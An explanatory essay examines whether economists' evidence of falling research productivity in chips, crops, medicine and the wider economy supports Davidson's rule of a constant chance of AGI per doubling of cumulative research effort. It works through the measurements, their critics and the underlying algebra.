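# Falling research productivity and the chance of an AGI breakthrough

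## What do "research productivity" and "chance per doubling" mean?

Research productivity is the amount of progress that a given amount of research yields. Economists have tracked it over decades in fields such as semiconductors, crop breeding and medicine, and in most of what they have measured it falls: each further step of the same size takes more researchers than the last. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence have borrowed this finding for a purpose of their own. They want to know how likely it is that researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a given period, and they use falling research productivity to settle how the odds build up as research accumulates. In outline the inference goes:

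1. In the fields that economists have measured, research productivity falls as research accumulates.
2. AI research is a field like those.
3. So each doubling of all AI research to date has the same chance of producing AGI.

The conclusion implies that an AGI breakthrough is as likely to come while total research grows from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years as while it grows from one million to two million, although the second step takes a hundred times as much work.

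The most developed version is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is usually treated as the start of the field. Once a year, this person hears how much research and computing went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what they should believe about when AGI will arrive. He deliberately leaves out all evidence about what AI systems can do, so his answer is a starting estimate to adjust with other evidence.

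The rule for counting attempts has a large effect on the forecast. If each calendar year is one attempt, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020, is 4%. If an attempt is a 1% increase in the total research so far, the estimate is 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computation behind the largest AI system gives 15%, though part of that rise comes from other changes he makes. The increase from 4% to 8% comes entirely from AI research growing faster than research in general. A forecaster who counts by percentage increases must therefore treat rapid growth in the field as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Davidson's reasons for counting that way include the economists' finding.

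### Effort and productivity

Research effort is the amount of research people do in a period, usually measured in researcher-years. A laboratory with 50 researchers puts in 50 researcher-years every year. Cumulative effort is the running total for a field. If 100 people work on a problem for ten years and 200 people work on it for the next five, the cumulative effort is 2,000 researcher-years. The inference is about cumulative effort, which keeps rising even when yearly effort stays level.

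The standard definition of research productivity, used by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, is the growth rate of whatever the field is trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers working on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* mostly counts "effective" researchers, meaning research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so that pay rises do not look like extra research. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise the number of transistors on a chip by 35% a year, and twenty years later the same growth rate takes 2,000 researchers. Research productivity has halved, even though chips are improving as fast as ever. In reality, the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth has risen more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s.

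Growth here means percentage growth, so going from one million transistors to two million counts the same as going from one billion to two billion. A fixed team that added the same number of transistors every year would therefore show falling research productivity, because the same addition is a shrinking percentage of the total. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

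### Quantities that grow and events that happen once

Chip density has a value every year, and half as much research would presumably have produced part of the improvement. The same is true of crop yields and death rates from heart disease. The growth rate in the definition of research productivity requires a quantity of this kind.

By contrast, a growth rate makes no sense for a mathematical proof. Either someone has proved the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) or nobody has. Something that has either happened or not is a threshold event. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled such problems by giving each a difficulty, D. The problem is solved once people have put D resources into it, and no part of it is solved before then. His other examples were an economically efficient fusion reactor and a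 machine superintelligence. He contrasted them with giving a laptop to every child, which is also hard, but its total cost can be estimated fairly well because it repeats one known job many times. Nobody knows D for a proof in advance, perhaps not even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt grants that a fixed D is a simplification, since some resources are better than others and researchers can be lucky.

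Researchers may make plenty of progress towards a threshold event before it happens, such as by proving lemmas or building reactors that almost break even. But estimating the probability of the event requires specifying how those partial results bear on D, which can't be worked out from a growth rate.

The inference works only if AGI is a threshold event, with a date before which nobody has built it and after which somebody has. Davidson's definition sets such a threshold, though it would be laborious to check. Ordinary usage is vaguer. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, 2026), describes how the term's meaning has shifted since it was confined to technical papers. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of the start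 of an AGI era. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. One existing test, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it when the testers used their standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Somebody still has to decide which score, on which test, would count as AGI, and a looser choice moves the threshold closer and raises every probability calculated from it.

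### The arithmetic of doublings

The chance per doubling is the probability that a threshold event happens during the next doubling of cumulative effort, given that it has not happened yet. Say mathematicians have put 5,000 researcher-years into a conjecture without proving it. A 5% chance per doubling means they have a one-in-twenty chance of proving it before the total reaches 10,000.

Three doublings with a 5% chance of success each give a total chance of about 14%, slightly less than 15%, because a later doubling matters only if the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all three fail is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before. The table counts all the effort so far as one unit.

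| Doubling | New effort it takes | Total effort at its end | Chance the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 5% |
| 2nd | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| 3rd | 4 | 8 | 14% |
| 10th | 512 | 1,024 | 40% |
| 14th | 8,192 | 16,384 | 51% |

The third doubling takes four times as much effort as the first but has the same 5% chance of success, so a researcher-year in the third doubling adds a quarter as much chance as one in the first. Total effort must grow about sixteen-thousandfold to reach a 50% chance of success. Returns diminish steeply but never reach zero, because each further doubling still adds a 5% chance.

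How many years these doublings take depends on the size of the workforce. In a field with 100,000 researcher-years behind it and a steady staff of 10,000, the first doubling takes ten years, the second twenty and the third forty, so the 14% is spread over seventy years. If cumulative effort instead grows by 11% a year, the rate Davidson uses for AI, it doubles about every six and a half years and the three doublings take about twenty. Under steady exponential growth, each year contains the same number of doublings, so the chance per year is also constant. With the same initial view of how hard AGI is, Davidson's estimates for 2036 rise from 3.2% if AI research grows by 3% a year to 11% if it grows by 21%.

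The inference from falling research productivity is that the chance is the same for each doubling, not whether it is 5% or 0.5%. At 0.5%, three doublings give a total chance of about 1.5%. Davidson chooses the chance per doubling by looking at how often comparable things have happened, such as the success of other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a plain-language guide to his report, concludes that the framework depends very heavily on this choice.

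"The same chance per doubling" refers to the underlying chance of producing AGI, not a forecaster's estimate of it. Davidson assumes that each percentage increase in effort has a constant but *unknown* chance of producing AGI, so a forecaster should lower the estimate as doublings pass without AGI. His starting estimate is about 6% for a doubling of researcher-years. Under his updating rule, with the settings he prefers, that is roughly 1 in 17, and each doubling without AGI adds one to the 17. At 11% annual growth, a little under ten doublings occurred between 1956 and 2020, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 26, or just under 4%. The same growth gives about 2.4 more doublings by 2036. The resulting chance of AGI by then is a little under 9%, close to the 8% that he reports from the full calculation.

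### Two gaps in the inference

Most of the evidence on research productivity comes from fields with a long record and an agreed measure of output, such as transistors per chip, bushels per acre, or deaths from a disease. Davidson relies on this evidence for one of the assumptions behind his counting rule, that steady progress in AI needs ever more researchers. Because he cites the general record of twentieth-century research, someone still has to show that AI research resembles the measured fields in the relevant way. It is not obvious what measure of AI progress would correspond to transistors per chip.

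A second gap would remain even if the resemblance were perfect. Falling research productivity describes how much research each further 1% of improvement takes, not which of those 1% steps, if any, will produce AGI. Davidson therefore also assumes that each 1% increase in the level of AI technology has the same chance of leading to AGI. Together with the claim about rising effort, this implies equal chances per doubling. He says the assumption is not trivial and mentions an alternative, that equal *absolute* increases in the level of technology have equal chances. This alternative is compatible with the same measurements of chips, crops and medicines but leads to a different forecast. Cotton-Barratt arrives at roughly equal chances per doubling without any economics, purely from not knowing how large D is, so the rule might also be right for reasons unrelated to research productivity.

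## What do studies of falling research productivity measure?

Most of the evidence that research productivity is falling comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., *American Economic Review*, 2020). For each field, Bloom and colleagues divided the growth rate by the number of researchers contributing to that growth.

To show that productivity had fallen, Bloom and his co-authors also needed a definition of steady productivity. They took it from Paul Romer's Nobel-winning 1990 model, in which a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year indefinitely, because each generation builds on all earlier discoveries. Romer admitted that exponential growth "is more like an assumption than a result of the model", a remark quoted in *Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website. If he was right, five times as many researchers should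 produce growth five times as fast. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had pointed out in 1995 that growth had not sped up like this. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate.

That comparison might mislead because it covers a whole economy. A growing economy makes more kinds of product and could be spreading its researchers across them, with no more researchers working on each product than before. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual fields.

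### Measuring research by what it costs

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts effective researchers because most of its data cover research spending but not headcount. It divides spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. A firm that spends $200 million when that income is $100,000 has 2,000 effective researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. Adjusting for consumer prices instead would make research productivity seem to fall even in Romer's model, where it is constant.

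Dividing by a wage also partly corrects for differences in talent. A laboratory that expands may have to hire less able people, but a recruit paid half as much as the others adds only half a researcher to the count. The economists acknowledge a weakness in this method. More people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less able than in 1970. In that case the wage series rises too slowly, and the decline in productivity looks steeper than it was. To see how much this could matter, the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) adds one percentage point a year to wage growth. This reduces the decline in productivity from 6.8% to 5.8% a year for chips, and from about 5% to about 4% for the whole economy.

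Duplication is another possible cause of low measured productivity. If two laboratories chase the same idea, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas. The main results ignore this, but in a robustness check Bloom and colleagues discounted extra researchers, so that sixteen times as many people counted as eight times as much research. Measured productivity in chips then fell by 5.1% a year. The adjustment is modest, but it matters in principle for the inference about AGI, because duplication depends on how many people are working at the same time, whereas Davidson's rule concerns all the work ever done. Duplication can therefore lower a field's measured productivity even if easy ideas remain.

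### The results

The table lists some of the findings. In some fields, research productivity fell by a larger factor than research effort rose, because growth also slowed.

| Field and period | Measure of progress | Effective researchers | Research productivity | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | −6.8% |
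| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | −9.9% |
| Wheat, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | −6.1% |
| Cotton, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | up 24-fold (clinical trials) | down 25-fold | −7.2% |
| 469 listed US firms, three decades | Sales | up 3.8-fold | down 9-fold | −11.1% |
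| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Total factor productivity | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | −5.1% |

The chip series is the simplest. The economists collected research budgets from 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, they counted only a share of the budget, estimated from the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. They took the growth rate as a constant 35% a year, or a doubling every two years, so the entire increase in researchers shows up as a fall in productivity. Other ways of dividing up the budgets give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, which shows how this kind of study can go wrong. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so a series based on Intel leaves out nearly all the researchers working at the start.

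The crop figures rest on rougher data. Yields come from the US Department of Agriculture and rose by about 1.5% a year on average. Research spending by crop comes from surveys in scattered years, eight of them between 1960 and 2001 for private seed research, and the economists interpolated the years between. The size of the 52-fold fall for corn is therefore less reliable than the direction of the change. The results also depend on which research is counted. Productivity falls for all four crops they studied if only breeding and genetic modification are included, but adding herbicides and pesticides shrinks the declines, and cotton shows a rise. An essay published by the OECD cites a review of broader measures of technical progress in US agriculture, which also slowed. Climate and pests do not easily explain the slowdown.

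For medicine, Bloom and colleagues had no spending figures by disease, so they counted either all scientific publications on a disease or only those reporting clinical trials. Their output measure was years of life saved per 1,000 people, which they calculated by multiplying the share of deaths the disease causes, the years of life a typical victim loses, and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. The results depend heavily on which input they used. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell 1.2-fold per publication but 4.8-fold per clinical trial. Productivity for cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, which led the economists to suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

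For individual companies, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research output by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker, and counts only decades in which a firm grew. Fewer than 5% of the firms had roughly constant research productivity, and in the three-decade sample about 12% had rising productivity. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, and listed firms that report research spending are an unusual group, so this evidence mainly helps show that chips and corn are not special cases.

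The whole-economy figure uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not due to labour and capital. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s because research effort grew 23-fold while this growth slowed by a factor of less than two.

The yearly decline in the last column of the table depends partly on how fast a field expands, so it doesn't rank fields by how fast they run out of ideas. Chip researchers' productivity falls by 7% a year while chip density grows by 35% a year, so by Bloom and colleagues' estimates each doubling of density lowers research productivity by only about 13%. After a doubling, keeping up the same growth takes about 15% more researchers. For the economy as a whole, a doubling of total factor productivity lowers research productivity by about 90%, and the same growth then takes more than ten times as many researchers. Growth economists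 express the steepness of these diminishing returns with the parameter φ, which is close to 1 for chips and well below zero for the economy. Semiconductors have among the gentlest diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured, and research productivity in the field fell fast because the world kept hiring more people to work on chips.

### Percentage gains and absolute gains

All of these results except the medical ones compare research effort with a percentage growth rate. The chip series looks very different in absolute terms. The table assumes that density doubled exactly every two years from 1971 to 2014, and sets every quantity except the growth rate to 1 at the start.

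| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 | about 3 million |
| Growth per year | 35% | 35% |
| Effective researchers | 1 | 18 |
| Percentage growth per researcher | 1 | 1/18 |
| Transistors added to a chip per year | 1 | about 3 million |
| Transistors added per year, per researcher | 1 | about 165,000 |

The productivity of chip researchers fell 18-fold if it is measured as the percentage growth in transistors per chip divided by research effort, but rose 165,000-fold if it is measured as the number of transistors added per chip divided by research effort. Both results follow from the steady doubling of transistor counts and the 18-fold growth in effort.

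Measuring absolute gains instead of percentage growth makes less difference in other fields. Crop yields that grow by 1.5% a year for forty years end up about 80% higher, so the bushels added each year also rise by about 80%. Seed research grew between 6-fold and 23-fold over that time, depending on the crop, so the extra bushels per researcher still fell, by roughly 3-fold to 13-fold. A similar calculation for the US economy also gives a fall of more than tenfold. Research productivity measured in absolute gains therefore fell where technology improved slowly, but rose in the one field where it improved fastest.

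The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, a short blog comment on the working paper, agreed that progress was getting harder when measured in percentages, but asked why that should be the benchmark. He added that it should surprise nobody that innovations do less for people's wellbeing once people are rich. He wrote that he had to think more about the question.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages because they define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, as much of growth theory does. They say that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit that definition. Percentages are also what matter for living standards, which depend on how far a household's budget goes, not on how many transistors it owns. But life expectancy rises in a straight line, with the highest national figure for women increasing by about 2.4 years per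 decade since 1840, so Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved for diseases and approvals for new drugs. Medical research would have looked even worse on a percentage scale.

Constant percentage growth is also specific to a particular period. Romer calculated that if income per person had grown by 2% a year for the past thousand years, someone in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year in today's money. Nobody could survive on that, so growth must have been slower in the past and sped up since. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a brief post on the Progress Forum, explains this acceleration by arguing that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them and put more into the search. Research productivity as economists measure it already includes some of the improvement in finding ideas, because better instruments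 raise what each researcher achieves. A falling figure means that such improvements have not kept up with the difficulty.

Davidson's assumption about equal percentage gains uses this scale as well as the finding. Bloom and colleagues chose the scale before they measured anything, so their measurements cannot justify using it.

### Have ideas become harder to find, or harder to use?

Some critics accept the arithmetic but dispute what it measures. Alexey Guzey and co-authors argued in a 2021 essay that economists should never use total factor productivity to measure innovation. It is a residual, so it picks up everything that changes output apart from labour and capital, including how well an economy allocates its workers among firms. Bloom and colleagues raise the same doubt and reply that no reasonable correction would change the basic point. They seem right that research productivity has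 fallen. For innovation to have kept pace with research effort since the 1930s, total factor productivity would have to understate modern innovation about fortyfold relative to then. The objection does make the precise figure of 41 less reliable, along with the estimate of how steep diminishing returns are for the economy as a whole. It doesn't affect the figures for chips, yields or deaths, which do not use total factor productivity.

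Another explanation, from a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, is that expanding research draws in people who would otherwise have done other work, so the average researcher becomes less suited to the job. According to the summary in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the resulting decline in productivity is temporary. This is plausible if the share of the workforce in research eventually stops rising. The wage adjustment should catch some of the effect, since less able researchers tend to earn less. How much it catches depends on how closely pay follows talent for research, which an average wage for all graduates reflects only roughly. If this explanation accounts for much of the decline, forecasters should not attribute the whole fall to ideas running out.

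The most direct challenge comes from Fort and colleagues themselves, whose paper first appeared in 2025 as a Census Bureau working paper. They object that Bloom's method infers the number of ideas from the growth of output. This works only if a given rate of new ideas always produces the same growth, which leaves no room for changes in regulation or competition. So they measured the two links separately. They matched US patents to Census records on nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021, and found:

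- Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. Among listed companies alone they fell slightly, which may explain why earlier work on such companies found a decline.
- When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% in the late 1970s and about 4.8% in the 2010s.
- Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time. What fell was the growth that patents did not account for, especially after 2002.

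They also checked whether patents had become trivial by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The number of these patents per research dollar rose sharply in the middle of the period, then fell, but ended higher than it began.

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay by Karthik Tadepalli in Asterisk, builds on the first version of this work to offer another explanation for slow growth. In its example, breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or think a new variety is too risky. Yields stagnate, and Bloom's method shows a fall in research productivity even though the breeders are as good as ever. Tadepalli thinks something similar has happened across the economy. He cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that average productivity within firms has grown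 about as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. He doesn't claim to know why, but suggests market power, regulation and finance as possible causes.

Patents are an imperfect measure too. Fort and colleagues note that firms keep some inventions secret, and that ideas nobody patents might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find. The two studies also contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues count the absolute number of new patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure growth as a percentage of what already exists. If the stock of useful ideas grew by more than half over the period, the 1.5-fold rise in new patents per dollar is still a decline on the percentage scale. Much of the disagreement is therefore DeLong's question applied to ideas instead of transistors. Fort and colleagues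 do show that the *number* of inventions per research dollar has held up, and that part of the slowdown in growth happened after the inventing was done.

AGI would exist as soon as somebody built it, whether or not any firm had worked out how to profit from it, so the relevant evidence is about invention. Firm-level and whole-economy figures mix invention with everything that happens afterwards. The number of transistors on a chip mixes them much less, since it measures what engineers managed to make. Research productivity in chips has fallen when progress is measured in percentage terms, but this field also has gentle diminishing returns and a huge rise in absolute gains.

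Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe the claim of falling research productivity as disputed and say that the alternative explanations have also drawn criticism. They count at least five measures of research productivity and say that these do not move together. For instance, publications per researcher have risen sharply, but measures of how far new work displaces old work have not.

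### Better chips and the first chip

Most of the case studies follow a product that already existed when the data begin. The chip series starts in 1971, after the integrated circuit had been invented, and tracks how many more transistors engineers could fit on a chip. It doesn't measure how much research that invention took. Economies also grow by adding new kinds of products, such as electric power after steam. Perhaps each product line gets harder to improve, and growth continues because people keep starting new ones.

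Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered it by assuming that no product ever improves and all growth comes from new kinds of product, as in Romer's original model. Under that assumption, research productivity across the whole economy is the productivity of finding new kinds of product, and it fell 41-fold. Their case studies address the opposite possibility, that research per product stayed level while the number of products grew. In both chips and seeds, research on a single type of product grew several-fold.

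The answer is less complete than it looks, because the economists didn't count the new lines. They inferred how fast new lines arrive from growth in total factor productivity, which they again measured in percentages. Suppose a team opens one new line every year. That is 10% growth when the economy has ten lines and 1% when it has a hundred. By Bloom's definition, the team's research productivity has fallen tenfold, although its chance of opening a line next year hasn't changed. Percentage growth may be the right measure for questions about living standards, but someone asking when a particular invention will arrive cares about the team's chance of opening a line.

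The economists also acknowledge that all of the increase in research could have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people worked on new ones with constant productivity. Research productivity would then fall in every field they measured, even though the search for new product lines was as fruitful as ever. They think this is unlikely because no existing growth model produces this outcome when population is growing. They also ask why more people would not go into finding new products if the work paid as well as before. They leave the question for future research.

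Recent evidence gives some support to the idea that new fields behave differently. Fort and colleagues link the surge in breakthrough patents in the late 1980s and 1990s to personal computers and the internet, and interpret it as the kind of burst of ideas that follows the opening of a field and then fades. They cite a 2026 paper by Fieler and Lee that finds such bursts when new classes of patent appear. They also cite a 2025 paper by Teng, which finds that chemists discover new functional groups of atoms more slowly than they used to, but that drugs combining the known groups have made up for the slowdown. If this interpretation is right, measured productivity within a field would rise at first and decline later, as it did for cancer research, and the decline would be little help in predicting when the next field will open.

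People disagree about which kind of event AGI would be. If it arrives through steady improvement of existing systems, the evidence on chips and crops at least concerns the right kind of work. If it needs something as new as the integrated circuit was, the best-measured series in this literature all begin too late to provide relevant evidence.

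## How is a constant chance of AGI per doubling derived?

Davidson uses a short piece of algebra to derive a constant chance of AGI per doubling from the economists' findings. He needs an equation for how research turns into technology, a limit on one number in that equation, and an assumption about how the level of technology relates to AGI. He works out the size of the chance separately.

### Jones's equation

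The equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. There Jones modified Romer's model, because more researchers had not brought the faster growth that it predicted. Davidson applies the modified equation to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant that sets how much each of them achieves. The returns parameter φ governs how past progress affects later research. If φ is 0, each researcher adds the same absolute amount to A however advanced the field is. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help later research, as when engineers use today's chips to design the next ones. If φ is negative, each discovery leaves less for the next researcher to find.

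Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate. Dividing that by L gives research productivity as economists define it:

research productivity = δ × A^(φ − 1)

When φ is 1, the exponent is zero and productivity stays constant, which is Romer's case. For any φ below 1, productivity falls as A rises. If φ is 0.5, for instance, researchers add more to A each year, but the percentage increase shrinks.

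Davidson's derivation needs φ to be below 1, and the studies of chips, crops and medicines support this for nearly every field that economists have measured. Cotton is an exception. When Bloom and colleagues include research on crop protection, research productivity for cotton rises with yield, which corresponds to a φ of about 2 or more. If φ were above 1, A would reach infinity after a finite amount of research, and the rest of the derivation would fail. One crop is a poor reason to expect φ above 1 in AI, but it shows that φ below 1 is a generalisation from data and could be false for a particular field.

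The form of the equation has weaker support. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviews models in which ideas drive growth, and Davidson notes that many such models reduce to roughly this equation. But a single fixed φ means that research productivity can only rise or only fall as a field advances, which doesn't fit cancer research, where it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. The equation describes long averages better than it describes any one field's history.

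### From researchers to cumulative effort

The next part is calculus:

1. Divide both sides of the equation by A^φ. The right-hand side is now just δ × L.
2. Add up both sides over time. Adding up L gives cumulative effort, R, so the right-hand side becomes δ × R. The left-hand side becomes A^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ).
3. Solve for A. The result is A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k is a positive constant.

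The output exponent m measures how strongly technology responds to research. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2, and doubling cumulative effort quadruples A. If φ is −1, then m is 0.5, and the same doubling raises A by about 41%. In either case, a 1% rise in R multiplies A by 1.01^m, whether R is a hundred researcher-years or a million.

Step 2 assumes that technology starts from nothing when research starts, but AI researchers in 1956 inherited logic, statistics and the digital computer. Including this inheritance changes the result to A = k(R + H)^m, where H is the amount of research it would take to produce the inherited technology. While R is small compared with H, doubling R barely increases A.

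If the count started from zero researcher-years, AGI would have been certain at once, because going from zero to one involves infinitely many 1% increases. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's original edition of the report, Davidson avoids this problem by assuming that AI technology was already growing steadily by 1956, which implies that some research came before. If ten people worked on AI in 1956 and the field was growing by 11% a year, the earlier work would come to about 95 researcher-years. He notes that economists often assume steady growth in this way.

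This assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose technology was not yet growing steadily in 1956, and each researcher at the start could raise it by 0.1% a year. Then H is 1,000 researcher-years if φ is 0, but 5,000 if φ is 0.8, roughly the value for chips, and 100,000 if φ is 0.99. If R grows 11% a year, it rises from 95 researcher-years in 1956 to about 75,000 by 2020, which is nearly ten doublings. With H at 5,000, R + H doubles only about four times. Eventually R becomes much larger than H, and the constant chance per doubling holds. Until then, the chance is closer to constant per *researcher-year*. This early period lasts longer when diminishing returns are gentler.

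Duplication causes a smaller problem. If people working at the same time chase the same ideas, L in the equation should be raised to a power below 1. Davidson says that this would not change his results, because he only uses the speed of AI progress relative to other fields. That seems right while the workforce grows steadily, since the discounted total is then still a fixed power of R. It would not hold for a crash programme. Suppose 10,000 people work for one year instead of 1,000 people working for ten. Bloom and colleagues tried a discount in which sixteen times as many people do eight times as much research. Under that discount, ten times as many people do only 5.6 times as much research per year, so the crash programme gets a little over half as much research from the same 10,000 researcher-years.

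### From technology to AGI

AGI first enters the derivation through the linking assumption. This assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same chance of producing AGI, though nobody knows what that chance is.

With m equal to 2, a 1% increase in research raises A by 2.01%, which amounts to two successive 1% increases. If each of those has a chance p, the 1% increase in research has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)², at whatever point in the field's history it comes. When m is not a whole number the argument needs a continuous version, in which the chance for a small increase in A is proportional to the increase in its logarithm. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after A rises from A₁ to A₂ is then (A₁/A₂)^h, where h is a fixed number that stands for how easily progress turns into AGI. Substituting A = kR^m gives:

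chance of no AGI while R goes from R₁ to R₂ = (R₁/R₂)^(h × m)

For a doubling, R₁/R₂ is one half, so the chance of AGI during the doubling is 1 − 2^(−h × m). Since R cancels out, this chance is the same for every doubling.

The algebra is sound, so the argument depends on the linking assumption that equal percentage increases in A have equal chances of producing AGI. Davidson makes this assumption partly because he doesn't know, to within several orders of magnitude, how many researcher-years AGI will take or how far A has to rise, and it spreads his belief across all those possibilities. He also thinks that each 1% increase involves a similar amount of qualitative progress. If equal absolute increases in A had equal chances instead, later 1% increases would be more and more likely to produce AGI, because they are larger in absolute terms. But it seems to him that impressive breakthroughs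 have not become more frequent per 1% increase.

The appeal to uncertainty is about what a forecaster should believe, and it applies directly to researcher-years, so anyone who finds it convincing could skip Jones's equation, as Cotton-Barratt did.

The observation about breakthroughs is a claim about the world that does need the equation, and the evidence for it is thin. In a footnote, Davidson says that growth in total factor productivity has not sped up as the scientific workforce has grown, and that life-changing discoveries don't seem to have sped up either, though he calls this second point more debatable. Even if he is right, these are facts about all inventions taken together. Inventions in general could arrive at a steady rate per 1% of progress while any particular one was nearly impossible until the parts it needed existed, then became likely within a few years. So a steady supply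 of breakthroughs is compatible with other linking assumptions for AGI.

### Why the steepness of diminishing returns doesn't matter

The final formula depends on φ only through m, and m appears only in the product mh. Any φ below 1 makes m positive and so gives a constant chance per doubling. The same rule holds whether research productivity in a field halves every ten years or every fifty.

Bloom and colleagues report steepness as β, roughly the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% rise in A. In Jones's equation β is 1 − φ, so m is 1/β. The table uses the version of their estimates that adds a percentage point a year to wage growth. The last column illustrates the chance per doubling if every 1% rise in A had a 0.1% chance of producing AGI.

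| Field | β | m | Effect on A of doubling R | Chance per doubling, if 0.1% per 1% of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seed research only | 6.4 | 0.16 | up 11% | 1.1% |
| US economy | 2.5 | 0.4 | up 32% | 2.7% |
| US agriculture | 1.6 | 0.6 | up 54% | 4.3% |
| Semiconductors, total factor productivity | 0.3 | 3.3 | up 10-fold | 21% |
| Semiconductors, transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 | up 32-fold | 29% |

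These exponents are rough. A β that rounds to 0.2 could correspond to an m anywhere from 4 to nearly 7. For the US economy, the headline series without the wage adjustment implies a β of about 3 and an m of about 0.3.

The spread in the last column means that the steepness would matter a lot if anyone knew h. For a given chance of AGI per 1% rise in technology, a doubling of research would be about ten times as likely to produce AGI in a field like chips as in one like the whole economy. Davidson never estimates h or m for AI. He sets the chance per doubling directly, which fixes the product of h and m, so errors in the measured exponents don't affect his forecast.

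This is partly an advantage, because β depends on how technology is measured, which is why the table gives two values for semiconductors. If engineers counted transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, β would double and m would halve. A 1% step on the new scale would equal two 1% steps on the old one, so h would double and the chance per doubling of research would stay the same. The choice of unit for AI technology therefore doesn't matter, as long as the candidates are powers of one another. A scale that rises by a fixed number of points each time transistor counts double, much as life expectancy rises by a fixed number of years, is not a power of the transistor count. Assuming equal chances per 1% on that scale would lead to a different rule.

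The form of the conclusion therefore depends on only one fact from the productivity literature, that φ is below 1. The disputes over whether economy-wide research productivity has fallen 41-fold matter here only if it might not have fallen at all.

### Setting the size of the chance

Davidson first picks a chance of AGI per calendar year. His central estimate is a 1 in 300 chance that AI research would produce AGI in its first year, which under his updating rule equals a 25% chance within a hundred years of sustained effort. He thinks anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is reasonable, and he describes all his arguments from comparable cases as fairly weak.

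A LessWrong commenter on Epoch AI's guide to the report called this useless, arguing that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The complaint is fair if it means that nobody can judge the odds for 1956 alone, but the forecast doesn't depend on that judgement. Someone who starts from a 25% chance over a century can work backwards to the chance for the first year, the first month or the first 1% of extra research, and the predictions come out almost identical. The century figure is still a guess, and people with different views of past technologies will choose different figures.

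To convert the chance per year into a chance per 1% of extra research, Davidson asks how fast a field would have to grow for the yearly figure to seem right. He chooses 4.3% a year, the average growth in effective researchers across all US research from 1930 to 2014, according to Bloom and colleagues. He then sets the chance per 1% so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecasts as it would from the yearly figure.

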